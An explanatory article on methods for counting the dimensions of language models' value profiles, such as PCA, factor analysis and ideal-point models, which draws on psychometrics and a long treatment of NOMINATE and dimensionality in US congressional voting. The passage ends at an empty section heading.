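# How many dimensions are needed to describe a language model's value profile

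## What does it mean to count the dimensions of a value profile?

A large language model is the type of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the questions people ask it, such as whether to take a new job or how to handle a quarrel with a friend, have no single right answer. Its answers tend to favour some values over others, perhaps encouragement over blunt accuracy. A value profile is a list of scores showing how strongly a model favours each of many values, or how it answers many value-laden questions.

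These lists can get very long. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, once identified 3,307 distinct values in Claude's conversations with users. In *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, they merged these by hand into 339 broader values and then compressed those into four axes. Each axis is a number line with a group of values at either end: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. Political scientists have long asked how many axes are right for describing legislators, and what makes a number right. Psychologists have long asked the same about people. Most of the tools for answering these questions come from those two fields.

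The number of dimensions determines which comparisons a profile allows. If one dimension captures nearly everything, a single score can rank models with little loss. A profile with four axes gives no overall ranking, but it can show that Claude Opus 4.7 leans towards caution and depth while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans towards warmth, deference and brevity. With the full list of 3,307 values, a researcher can look up one value or set two against each other. Anthropic did the latter in a separate project, giving twelve models from several developers scenarios in which two of the values conflict. Compressing the list is tempting because nobody can take in thousands of such comparisons at once.

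### The table behind the profile

The count starts from a table with one row per model and one column per item. An item is a question, vote, scenario or value label on which the researcher scores every model, and each cell holds one score. For example, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, put more than 1,300 questions from 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. They then reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, which left a table of 50 rows and 45 columns.

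A dimension, or axis, is a number line that the researcher infers from the table. Each model has one position on it. Statisticians also call this position a score, but "position" avoids confusion with the scores in the table. A loading is a number that measures how strongly an item is tied to a dimension. An invented example, in which six models are each scored from 0 to 100 on four values, shows how dimensions, positions and loadings are related.

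| Model | Position | Warmth | Humour | Accuracy | Caution | Caution, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 20 | 25 | 90 | 65 | 35 |
| B | −2 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| C | −1 | 40 | 35 | 70 | 55 | 65 |
| D | +1 | 60 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| E | +2 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| F | +3 | 80 | 55 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Average | 0 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Loading | | +10 | +5 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

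Leave the last column aside for a moment. The other four value columns hold 24 scores, and one rule produces every one of them:

score = column average + loading × position

Model B's accuracy is 60 + (−10 × −2) = 80. Anyone who knows a model's position, plus the averages and loadings, can fill in its whole row, so the table has one dimension.

In the altered caution column, the middling models C and D are the most cautious, and A and F the least. No loading makes the rule fit this column, because A and F are at opposite ends of the line but have the same caution score. Each model needs a second position: −1, 0, +1, +1, 0, −1 from A to F. With a loading of 15 on caution and zero on everything else, these positions reproduce the new column exactly. Models B and E are equally cautious but far apart on warmth, so a single score that ranks models by warmth no longer indicates how cautious they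 are.

### Three methods, and why they can disagree

Real tables contain noise, and the researcher has to estimate the positions from them. Three families of methods do this, and they do not always give the same number of dimensions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each column's average, then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variation, until none is left. The full set of components is only a rotation and reflection of the original data, as *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) explains, so PCA reduces the number of dimensions only when we drop the later components.

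On the altered toy table, PCA yields two components, which explain 87.5% and 12.5% of the variation. Many researchers first rescale the columns so that each has the same spread. Here, that changes the shares to 75% and 25%, because three of the four equally weighted columns move together. The models and the number of components stay the same. A percentage of "variation explained" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the columns were scaled.

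Factor analysis, which psychologists have used since at least 1904, adds an assumption. It treats each item as part shared and part private: some of its variation comes from a few dimensions that other items also reflect, and the rest is noise or something peculiar to that item. Owen and Wang (2015), in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, write the data as a signal, which a few dimensions can reproduce, plus noise whose size differs from item to item. In terms of correlations the model is

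R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where R holds the correlations between items, Λ the loadings, and Ψ the private variance of each item. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, spell out one way to compute it. The analyst guesses the private part of each item, subtracts it from R, extracts the largest dimensions from the remainder, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers stop moving.

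In principle, this method finds only one dimension in the altered table. The new caution column correlates with none of the others, so all of its variance goes into Ψ. A second factor would appear only if the researcher added another item that correlated with caution. Plisiecki and colleagues use PCA weights for some questionnaires and factor loadings for others, but they caution that the two quantities, though they look alike, are not identical.

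Ideal-point models suit yes-or-no answers. They place models and items as points in the same space and assume that agreement becomes less likely as the distance between them grows. In *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (Chen, Ying and Zhang, 2020), the probability of a yes is 2/(1 + eˣ), where x is the squared distance. Agreement is certain at distance zero, about 54% likely at distance 1, and under 4% likely at distance 2. A computer searches for the arrangement of points that best accounts for the observed answers. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) describes how NOMINATE, the best-known method for legislators' votes, compares a legislator's distances to two points, one for the policy that a yea stands for and one for the policy that a nay stands for. Both methods belong with item response theory, the branch of test theory that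 derives the probability of each answer from hidden positions of respondents and items. In its classical models, the probability of a yes either only rises or only falls as a respondent moves along a dimension, so a respondent cannot overshoot an item.

An ideal-point model needs only one dimension here, where PCA needed two, because it allows an item's scores to peak in the middle of the line. If the altered caution item is at zero on the toy line, warmth and humour are beyond F, and accuracy is beyond A, then the models nearer each item have the higher scores on it, so one line gives the correct order in every column.

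Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, proved a more general result of this sort. They imagined a legislature whose members stand at equal intervals on one left–right line. If the data give reliable distances only between members who stand close together, a standard mapping method bends the line into a horseshoe, which takes more than one axis to draw. Mapping 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives by their positions on 669 recorded votes produced two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA gave much the same picture. So an extra axis may reflect a real second way of differing or just the bend in the first axis. Plotting the positions usually helps to tell which.

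### Dimensions and clusters

A cluster is a group of models, values or conversations that lie close together, while a dimension is a line along which they differ. Anthropic's project used clustering to merge 3,307 values into 339, and then identified four dimensions, or axes.

Counting dimensions is easy to confuse with counting types of respondent because factor analysis also groups things, but it groups questionnaire items. In their part of *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, Šimon Kucharský and Ingmar Visser used latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into types. They point out that finding these types cannot directly show how many factors a questionnaire has.

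A factor model can also find a dimension in data that contain only clusters. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, a study of how people answer gibberish questions, Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) simulated 200 respondents of four distinct types. The types had no natural order, and individuals did not differ by degree on any scale, yet a single-factor model fitted the data perfectly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that language models vary continuously along an axis, since the same result might arise from a few clusters, each reflecting one developer's house style.

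### Summary, prediction and cause

Much of the disagreement over the number comes from people asking different things of the same table.

For a researcher who wants a summary, the question is how many dimensions capture most of the variation. In the table that Plisiecki and colleagues built, the first component accounts for 47.1% of the variation, the next two for 12.0% and 6.8%, and the first five together for 74.0%. There is no correct cutoff, because each further component either improves the summary or leaves it unchanged. The choice depends on how much loss the reader will accept.

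Predicting answers the analyst has not seen is a stricter test, because an extra dimension may fit the noise in the answers already collected and make the predictions worse. Owen and Wang hide some rows and columns of the table, fit a factor model to the rest, and check the fit against the hidden part. They show that some factors are too weak to detect. Others, which they call harmful, are strong enough to detect but too weak to estimate accurately, so including them makes the recovered signal worse. The best number of factors for prediction can therefore be lower than the true number.

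It also matters which unseen answers the dimensions are meant to predict. Meisels and colleagues note that when researchers estimate the same politicians' ideal points from votes, campaign platforms or donations, the estimates agree strongly when both parties are taken together but only weakly within each party. So a dimension that predicts further votes well may predict little else.

The hardest version of the question is how many separate causes produced the answers. Finding dimensions that summarize the answers well or predict new ones doesn't settle this. Owen and Wang see no reason why real-world causes must be few, and the factors a method recovers may be mixtures of them. The large first component in the questionnaire data looks like such a mixture. Plisiecki and colleagues linked it both to how readily a model claims inner experiences and to how socially desirable its answers are.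 Yet six properties of the questions, as judged by human raters, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely questions followed the component. Two causes can also appear as a single dimension. If every developer that trained its models for warmth also trained them for brevity, no analysis of the finished table of answers could separate the two.

Anthropic's four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values, which is low for a summary but does not by itself show that four axes are too few. The data are labels marking each of 339 values as present or absent in a single conversation, and a good part of the remaining 85% is probably labelling error and one-off detail that no axis should capture. The axes also do not identify causes, and Anthropic acknowledges that it does not yet understand why the values shift from model to model.

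### Models, conversations and roles

So far each row has been a model, but a row can also be a conversation with one model, or a role that the model is told to play. These tables record different kinds of variation, so they might not share the same axes.

Psychologists face this problem when they study people, because a correlation between people can have the opposite sign within one person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives the example that faster people tend to be more accurate, but any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance …*, had 101 young adults do nine cognitive tasks on about 100 separate days. The general factor that dominates comparisons between people was much less prominent in individuals' day-to-day variation. They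 suggest this is because the two kinds of variation have different causes. Genes, for example, differ between people but stay the same from day to day, while the weather changes daily but is much the same for neighbours.

Both the number of dimensions and their content can change. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, reports a study in which Molenaar and Campbell gave individuals a "Big Five" personality questionnaire repeatedly over time and analyzed each person separately. They found two, three or four factors, depending on the person.

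The ways a language model's values vary between conversations may not be the ways models differ from one another. Training differs between models but stays fixed across conversations with any one of them, while the user's topic and tone change with each conversation. Anthropic derived its axes from 309,815 conversations with three Claude models, after controlling for task, topic and the values the user expressed, and then averaged each model's conversations to get its profile. The axes therefore describe how conversations differ. The models' average positions on them are close together, with none of the reported leanings more than 0.24 standard deviations from the overall mean. Models may differ more in some direction along which conversations vary little.

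Zhao and colleagues handled the two levels in the opposite order. They collected 345,667 records of models doing tasks as agents, filtered and sampled these down to 27,803 records from 80 models, and removed the effects of the task and the surrounding software. They kept a feature of behaviour only if, among other tests, at least 10% of its remaining variation lay between models. Then they averaged each model's records into one row and ran the factor analysis. This design does aim at differences between models, but up to 90% of a retained feature's remaining variation could still lie between runs of the same model.

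*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) counts dimensions across roles. Three models were instructed to play 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. The columns are activations, the numbers inside the network as it produces text, rather than answers or value labels. Covering 70% of the variation took between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model. That count measures how widely one model's character can range on request, so it could be large even if all models behaved identically by default.

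### At most one dimension fewer than the models

N models can differ along at most N − 1 dimensions, however many items a researcher uses. Two models always lie on a single line. A third adds at most one new direction, which makes a plane, and each further model can add one more. Once the analyst subtracts the column averages, the scores in each column sum to zero, so the last model's row follows from the others and only N − 1 rows are free to vary. *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) derives the same bound for any set of data points. The number of dimensions also can't exceed the number of items, so the six toy models, with four items, could differ along at most four dimensions.

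Studies of language models run into this limit because they usually have many questions but few distinct models. Only two of the 50 models that Plisiecki and colleagues tested answered every question on a questionnaire about coping with stress, so one component necessarily explained 100% of their differences. On HEXACO, a personality questionnaire of 100 questions, 31 models gave complete answers, and parallel analysis, a test against random data, returned 30 dimensions, the most possible with 31 models. Neither count is good evidence of how models are organised. The shortage of models also restricts the choice of method. With 29 models and 428 exam questions, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) had to abandon confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure that the researcher fixes in advance, because the correlations between questions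 did not form a usable matrix.

The limit applies to Anthropic's value cards too. They place three models on four axes, but three points always fit in a plane, so the differences between the models' average positions have at most two dimensions. Four axes may well be a reasonable number for describing how conversations differ.

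## When do one or two dimensions describe how legislators vote?

Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analysed almost every roll-call vote in the US Congress from 1789 to 1985. In a roll-call vote, the clerks record each member's choice. The data cover 9,759 members of the House of Representatives, 1,714 senators and 70,234 votes, which makes about 10.4 million choices. They found that one dimension accounts for most of the choices and that a second matters in some periods, although a dataset of that size could have needed hundreds of dimensions.

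### The spatial model of voting

Their method, NOMINATE, assumes that each member has an ideal point, which is the member's favorite position in a policy space. It also assumes that the member prefers whichever of a vote's two outcomes is closer to that point. The yea outcome is the proposal, and the nay outcome is usually the status quo.

Suppose the space is a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right), with a proposal at 0.4 and the status quo at −0.2. Members to the right of the midpoint, 0.1, should vote yea, and members to the left should vote nay. In two dimensions, the two groups are separated by a cutting line, which passes through the midpoint between the two outcomes at right angles to the line joining them.

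Members don't always vote this way. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, imagine a moderate hawk who votes for a smaller defence budget because a niece has promised dinner and a night at the opera. The model treats all such reasons as random error. In the version that Poole, Lewis and colleagues describe in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, the value a member places on an outcome at distance d, apart from the error, is

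u = β × exp(−w²d² / 2)

and the probability of a yea is

P(yea) = exp(u for yea) / [exp(u for yea) + exp(u for nay)]

Here w is the weight of the dimension, and β sets how much distance matters relative to chance. With several dimensions, the analyst adds up w²d² across them. At the software's starting values of β = 15 and w = 0.5, a member at the cutting point of 0.1 has a 50% probability of voting yea. The probability is 61% for a member at 0.3, 84% for one at 0.9 and 22% for one at −0.5.

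Errors should therefore be most common near the cutting line. Poole and Rosenthal plotted the 1978 Senate vote on the Panama Canal treaty and a 1981 vote on science funding, and most of the errors were near the line. The formula also makes an outcome's value to a member fall with distance in a bell shape, so a member very far from both outcomes sees little difference between them.

### How NOMINATE finds the positions

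NOMINATE, short for Nominal Three-Step Estimation, estimates both the members' ideal points and the location of every outcome from the yeas and nays alone. It uses no information about parties or the content of bills.

The method begins with how often pairs of members vote together. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, compare this to drawing a map from a table of driving distances between cities. In the Senate of 1967–68, Sparkman, an Alabama Democrat, took the opposite side from Hill, also an Alabama Democrat, on 10% of votes and from Gruening, an Alaska Democrat, on 49%, so Sparkman belongs close to Hill and far from Gruening. The resulting map gives members rough starting positions.

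The three steps then improve on them:

1. Hold the members still, and move the two outcomes of each vote to wherever they make the actual yeas and nays most probable.
2. Hold the outcomes still, and move each member in the same way.
3. Hold all the positions still, and re-estimate β.

The program repeats the cycle until the positions hardly change, in practice until they correlate at 0.99 or higher with those from the previous round. Everson and colleagues compare this to climbing a hill by always stepping in the steepest upward direction. The program might settle on positions that are better than any close alternatives but not the best overall, so it is worth running it from several starting points. Poole and Rosenthal did this for one House and one Senate and got almost the same map each time.

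They also tested the method on simulated votes by 101 imaginary senators whose true positions they knew. When 14% of choices were errors, the estimated positions predicted the same vote as the true positions 96% of the time if the true positions had one dimension and 94% of the time if they had two.

The method works well only if members sometimes make errors by voting for the outcome farther from their own position. Without these errors, the votes would show the order of members along a line but not the distances between them.

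Researchers using NOMINATE choose the number of dimensions themselves. They fit the model with one dimension, then two, then three, and use a measure of fit to judge whether each improvement justifies the extra dimension.

### Measuring the fit

The obvious measure of fit is the percentage of choices that the model classifies correctly, meaning that the member is on the predicted side of the cutting line. Lopsided votes inflate this percentage because they are easy to predict. If a vote splits 95 to 5, guessing that every member sides with the majority is correct for 95% of members.

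Aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE, corrects for this by counting only improvements on that guess. Guessing the majority side gets every minority vote wrong, so the number of minority votes is the number of errors to beat. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, give the formula, which in words is

APRE = (total minority votes − total model errors) / total minority votes

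A score of 1 means that the model makes no errors, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the majority. The score can also be negative. For a single vote the same calculation gives the proportional reduction in error, or PRE. Here is an invented chamber of 100 members that takes three votes:

| Vote | Minority votes | Model errors | Classified correctly | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
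| A | 40 | 10 | 90% | 0.75 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 94% | 0.80 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 92% | 0.20 |
| All three | 80 | 24 | 92% | 0.70 |

The model classifies 276 of 300 choices correctly, or 92%. Guessing the majority gets 220 right, or 73%. APRE is (80 − 24) / 80 = 0.70, so the model removes 70% of the errors that guessing the majority would make. The model classifies a higher percentage of choices correctly on vote C than on vote A, but on vote C it barely improves on guessing the majority. Vote C has little effect on APRE because APRE weights each vote by the size of its minority. An unweighted average of the three votes' error reductions would be 0.58.

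The correction makes a large difference in real data. For the 1967–68 Senate, Poole and colleagues report that one dimension classifies 80.5% of choices correctly, with an APRE of 0.35, and two dimensions classify 84.3% correctly, with an APRE of 0.48. One dimension therefore removes only about a third of the errors that guessing the majority would make. The second adds only 3.8 percentage points of accuracy but removes about another eighth of those errors.

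### One dimension for most of American history, sometimes two

Over the whole period from 1789 to 1985, Poole and Rosenthal's one-dimensional model correctly classified 83.0% of choices in the House and 81.3% in the Senate. A second dimension raised these figures to 85.2% and 84.5%. A third added only one more percentage point in the Senate and required estimating 77,479 more parameters. They concluded that Congress has about one and a half dimensions: one that matters throughout, and another that is sometimes important but always weaker overall.

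*DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) fitted two dimensions to the votes from 1789 to 2014 and correctly classified 87.8% of votes in the House (APRE 0.64) and 86.1% in the Senate (APRE 0.59). Part of the rise from earlier figures comes from recent Congresses, where voting is nearly one-dimensional and the model classifies at least 90% of votes correctly.

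In most periods the first dimension runs from left to right and separates the parties over the government's role in the economy. The second mattered most in two periods, which McCarty and colleagues date to roughly 1829–1851 and 1937–1970, when it captured divisions over race. The standard example is a Southern Democrat of the New Deal era who voted with the party's liberals on economic policy but against them on anti-lynching bills. One number can't describe such a member, because economic liberals could be on either side of civil rights.

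Poole and Rosenthal's figures for House votes on slavery and civil rights show that the second dimension matters only in some periods. The last two columns give the reduction in error compared with guessing that every member votes with the majority.

| Years | Issue | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837–38 | Slavery | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1851–52 | Slavery | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 1853–54 | Slavery | 0.79 | 0.83 |
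| 1941–42 | Civil rights | −0.01 | 0.73 |
| 1957–58 | Civil rights | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 1977–78 | Civil rights | 0.56 | 0.58 |

In 1941–42 and 1957–58, members' positions on the main left–right dimension did not help predict their votes on civil rights. By 1977–78, they predicted those votes nearly as well as positions on two dimensions together. McCarty and colleagues explain that after Congress passed the main civil rights laws of the 1960s, disputes about race became disputes about redistribution, such as welfare and subsidised housing, which divided members along the existing left–right dimension. The old split between Northern and Southern Democrats also faded.

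Slavery had moved onto the first dimension in a different way. It divided both the Democrats and the Whigs until the party system broke apart in the early 1850s. As Republicans replaced Whigs, slavery became the main division between the parties, and one dimension was enough to describe votes on it. Even an important issue needs its own dimension only when it divides members differently from the other issues of the day.

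Other regional disputes also appear in the second dimension, but less strongly. *About the project*, on the Voteview website that now publishes NOMINATE scores, lists currency, nativism and "lifestyle issues" alongside slavery and civil rights as matters this dimension has captured.

The descriptions of the two dimensions depend on how the analyst rotates the axes. For the decades after the Second World War, Poole and Rosenthal describe one dimension as economic and the other as regional or social. If the axes are rotated by about 45 degrees, one dimension separates liberals from conservatives within each party and the other measures party loyalty. The rotation doesn't change the fit, and Poole and Rosenthal consider both interpretations informative.

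The second dimension became less useful for describing votes in the postwar Senate. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks fitted one to four dimensions to each Senate from 1945 to 2010. Each extra dimension gave only a modest gain in aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE). These gains shrank towards zero over time, and in the most recent of these Senates even the second dimension added nothing. McCarty and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for about 93% of choices in the Congress that began in 2007.

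The spatial model fits votes poorly from roughly 1815 to 1825, after the Federalist party's collapse left the country with a single party, and in the early 1850s, when the Whigs were collapsing. For the House of 1851–52, one dimension classifies 70.2% of choices correctly, and four classify only 78%. McCarty and colleagues report that even ten or more dimensions fit poorly in these periods. Poole and Rosenthal conclude that voting is either low-dimensional or, in spatial terms, chaotic, with "no middle ground". They tested high-dimensional models on only three Houses, which is weak evidence for such a general rule. Still, the results show that a poor fit in one dimension is not, by itself, evidence for several.

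### Koford's objection

One dimension classifies more than 80% of choices correctly, but Koford (1989), in *Dimensions in Congressional Voting*, argued that much of this success would occur even if the votes were not one-dimensional at all.

If members are spread evenly over a disc, with economic policy running left to right and civil rights bottom to top, a bill that concerns both issues equally has a diagonal cutting line between the yes and no votes. An analyst who knows only the members' economic positions can still predict most of their votes, because the diagonal separates most members on the far left from most on the far right, as a vertical line would. Economic positions don't help only when a bill is purely about civil rights, and even then, predicting that every member votes with the majority gets more than half of the votes right.

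Koford tried several assumptions about how votes would look if they were not one-dimensional, and found that one dimension still classified 66–75% of choices correctly. That leaves much less for a real left–right dimension to explain. If a one-dimensional model classifies 83% of choices correctly, it gains 17 of a possible 34 points over a 66% baseline, or half, and 8 of 25 over a 75% baseline, or about a third. After rescaling several published studies this way, Koford put the success of one dimension at 25–50% and judged second and third dimensions to be important.

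Poole and Rosenthal replied with two calculations. They first tested how well the second dimension alone classifies legislators' choices. In the House, it classifies 70.8% correctly on average, compared with 84.3% for the first dimension and 66.7% for guessing that everyone votes with the majority. The first dimension did better in all 99 Houses. If the two were equally important, the second should sometimes have done better.

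This comparison somewhat favours the first dimension, because NOMINATE fits it first and then fits the second to the variation that remains. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would also change how well each dimension fits the votes on its own, but not how well the two fit them jointly.

The other calculation addresses the baseline directly. Poole and Rosenthal assumed that members and cutting lines were spread evenly over a two-dimensional space, and that votes were as close or lopsided as the real ones. If members never erred, one dimension would classify 78.9% of choices correctly. That is close to the roughly 80% it achieves in practice, which seems to support Koford.

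But real members do err. Even the two-dimensional model classifies only about 83.5% of choices correctly, so the fair comparison is a two-dimensional world with 16.5% errors. One dimension would then get 78.9% of the 83.5% right. It would also get 21.1% of the 16.5% right by accident, where its own mistake happened to cancel the member's. The total is

83.5 × 0.789 + 16.5 × 0.211 = 69.4%

One dimension does more than ten points better than this benchmark, which is even lower with more dimensions. Even without errors, the benchmark is 74.8% for three dimensions and about 73% for four. Poole and Rosenthal infer that the real space must be nearly one-dimensional.

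The reply refutes the idea that Congress has two or more equally weighted dimensions. It is weaker against a milder version of Koford's claim, in which one dimension is dominant but the others are too large to ignore, because the calculation assumes that members are spread equally far in every direction. The two sides debated the question in Poole, Rosenthal and Koford (1991), *On Dimensionalizing Roll Call Votes in the U.S. Congress*, where Koford still held that "much roll call voting in Congress does not fit a single dimension."

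Koford's point about baselines holds whichever side is right about Congress. APRE already addresses much of it, because its baseline of guessing the majority gets about two-thirds of choices right, which is the low end of Koford's range. The one-dimensional APRE of 0.35 for the 1967–68 Senate is also within the 25–50% that Koford calculated. So part of the disagreement was about whether to report the same result as 80% of choices classified correctly or as a 35% reduction in error.

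### Conditions under which few dimensions suffice

The spatial model describes how legislators choose, given their positions, and would work just as well with fifteen dimensions as with one. The low number of dimensions is a fact about Congress rather than the model, and it seems to depend on several features of the institution.

Stable parties are the clearest condition. Both of the periods that fit badly came when one party was collapsing and its replacement was not yet established. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks cite research showing that the stability and low dimensionality of voting disappeared in the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties. State legislatures without strong two-party competition show something similar. It is less clear what parties contribute. They may bring together people who already agree, or press members to vote as a team. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks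 also use simulations to argue that polarised parties can make many dimensions look like one.

Legislators' positions on different issues also have to be correlated. The political scientist Philip Converse called this "constraint", meaning that someone's views on one or two issues predict their views on many seemingly unrelated ones. A member of Congress who wants a higher minimum wage probably also wants lower defence spending, although neither position implies the other. When positions are correlated like this, one dimension can describe a legislature's votes on dozens of subjects.

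A rival explanation is that Congress votes on too few subjects at a time for more dimensions to appear. Poole and Rosenthal tested this by sorting House votes into issue categories and measuring how concentrated each Congress's agenda was. The model fitted Congresses with more varied agendas slightly better, not worse, which they attributed to the early Congresses having both narrow agendas and poor fits. But their categories were broad, and studies that examine votes issue by issue have found more dimensions.

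The third condition is that each legislator holds the same position on every subject. Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland (2021) formalize this in *Multiple Ideal Points* with a model that allows each legislator a separate ideal point for every policy area, such as agriculture or defence. If each legislator's ideal point is the same in every area, the model reduces to the ordinary model, which has one ideal point per legislator. A legislator who is conservative on defence and moderate on farming does not meet this condition, and a single score for that person is an average that may describe neither position.

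Members of Congress hold consistent positions over time. Allowing each member's position on the dimensions to change steadily over a career improves the classification of votes by only about one percentage point, and positions have hardly changed since the Second World War. This consistency makes it possible to forecast votes.

To forecast the Senate's 1987 vote on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, Poole and Rosenthal took senators' positions from their 1985 votes. Arlen Specter had announced that he would oppose Bork, and Charles Grassley that he would support him, so the point dividing the two sides had to lie near or between them. Poole and Rosenthal split the four senators in between evenly and assigned newcomers to their party's side, which gave a forecast of 59–41 against Bork. The result was 58–42, and the model correctly predicted 93 of the 100 senators' votes. The forecast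 needed the two announcements because the model can't predict where a new question will divide the chamber. Poole and Rosenthal admit that they cannot explain why Bork lost when the Senate had confirmed Antonin Scalia, perhaps an equally conservative nominee, without a vote against.

Consistency is hardest to maintain when members care about different issues. Koford (1994) argues in *What Can We Learn About Congressional Politics from Dimensional Studies* that the method fails when the relative strength of members' preferences varies from issue to issue. A member from a farming state may care a lot about crop subsidies and little about urban transport, while a colleague from a large city has the opposite priorities. Both gain by trading votes, and each then casts a vote that their ideal point would not predict.

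Koford expects such trades over regulation and over spending that benefits particular places, but not over redistribution, which fits the spatial model. Poole and Rosenthal's results partly support this. From the 1960s onwards, agriculture was consistently the worst-fitting of their six issue categories, and they considered voting on it to be largely non-spatial by the 1970s and 1980s. They suspect the same is true of any issue that moves money to particular regions.

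## When do one or two dimensions fail to describe votes?

Few votes in Congress are about farming, so a model can describe those votes badly and still classify well over 80% of all choices correctly. Critics of low-dimensional models have found other cases where a model fits the votes well overall but fits some of them poorly. They have also found disagreements that never appear in the voting record.

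### Pooling votes on different subjects

Suppose farm bills supply 3% of the minority votes in a Congress, and a dimension for farming would raise APRE, the share of minority votes that the model explains, from 0.3 to 0.8 on those bills. Over the whole Congress, APRE would rise by only 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. Researchers in this field informally require a dimension to add more than 0.02, so they would drop this one. If nine other subjects were like farming, each dividing members in its own way, researchers would drop all ten dimensions and describe 30% of the minority votes badly.

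The idea that members sort issues into separate areas is older than NOMINATE. The political scientist Aage Clausen studied votes from 1953 to 1964 and concluded that members hold consistent positions within each of five areas: government management, social welfare, civil liberties, international involvement and agriculture. *Dimensionality in Congressional Voting*, a master's thesis by Ringenberg (2012), reports that Poole and Rosenthal tested these areas on the Congress of 1977–78 and found that they did not produce separate dimensions. Ringenberg objects that Clausen covered a longer period and expected the areas to change over time.

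In *Dimensions, issues, and bills*, Crespin and Rohde (2010) tested whether one left–right dimension was enough to describe votes on appropriations bills, which set the government's annual spending. If it were, votes on different subjects would put representatives in the same order. Crespin and Rohde examined every roll call on the 13 annual bills over eight Congresses and found that voting was multidimensional and that members were not ideologically consistent across subjects. According to Ringenberg, the military, foreign affairs and agriculture stood out.

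Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016), in *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, analyzed votes on individual bills from 1955 to 2008 and found that complex voting patterns were the norm. The more votes they pooled, the fewer dimensions they observed and the more dominant the liberal–conservative one appeared. They used optimal classification, a method related to NOMINATE that places legislators as points and roll calls as dividing planes so as to classify as many choices correctly as possible (Voteview, *How The Optimal Classification Scaling (OC) Program Works*). The method assumes that preferences have a single peak and are symmetric, but not that they follow a particular formula.

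Small groups of votes can also make the number of dimensions seem too high, because an extra dimension fits noise much more easily when a bill has ten roll calls than when a Congress has a thousand. The results for single bills therefore don't prove that each bill has several real dimensions. The finding that members change order from subject to subject is harder to explain by noise.

Ringenberg avoided small groups by fitting two dimensions to all the votes and measuring the angle of each vote's cutting line. A vertical line means only left–right position matters for that vote, and a horizontal line means only the second dimension does. The left–right dimension performed poorly on many of the subjects where Ringenberg expected regional or local interests to matter. Abortion also became more prominent over time, while the separate dimension for civil rights disappeared.

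Defenders of one dimension can accept all of this. A separate scale for farm bills predicts votes on those bills better, but it is of little use for other subjects. Someone comparing members across a whole Congress may reasonably give up some accuracy for a single score.

### Estimating a position for each subject

A researcher who wants a position for each subject can't get comparable scores by running NOMINATE separately on each group of votes, because each run produces its own scale. A score of 0.5 on defence and 0.2 on farming might be the same position. Comparing members' ranks instead can mislead when a group contains few votes.

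The multiple-ideal-point model of Moser and colleagues uses a compromise called partial pooling. They sorted House votes from 1981 to 2016 into 17 subjects and let each member have up to 17 positions on one common line. The model groups the subjects on which a member seems to hold the same position and estimates that position from all the votes in the group. One member might need a single position for every subject, while another might need one for farming and a second for everything else.

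"Full stayers" are members who hold the same position across all subjects. They tie the subjects to a common scale, much as a few people who sit two exams make it possible to compare the marks. Earlier methods required the researcher to name these members in advance, but this method estimates who they are.

Adding a second dimension to an ordinary model gives every member a second number, even those whose votes the first dimension already explains. This model gives another position only to members who need one to explain their votes, so the number of positions can differ from member to member.

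The estimated share of full stayers, members who hold the same position on every subject, was low in the 1980s and rose from the early 1990s. The House of 2009–10 had the fewest inconsistent members, but 100 of the 400 or so members in the analysis probably still held more than one position. Ron Paul, a Texas Republican whom the one-dimensional model places at the conservative extreme, was more liberal on banking and civil rights than on most other subjects. Among members who shifted position on banking, most Republicans moved left and most Democrats moved right.

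In 2011–12 the share of full stayers fell sharply, while NOMINATE's first dimension remained just as dominant. A dominant first dimension is therefore weak evidence that each member takes the same position on every issue.

The subjects that need their own dimension change over time. Moser and colleagues found that housing, labour and macroeconomic policy were among the least consistent subjects in 1985–86 but fitted the common line well from about 2007. They still consider one dimension usually adequate for the House. In 2009–10 it misplaced perhaps a quarter of the members on some subjects, but that error may be acceptable to a researcher who needs a single number for each member.

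### Disagreements that never reach a vote

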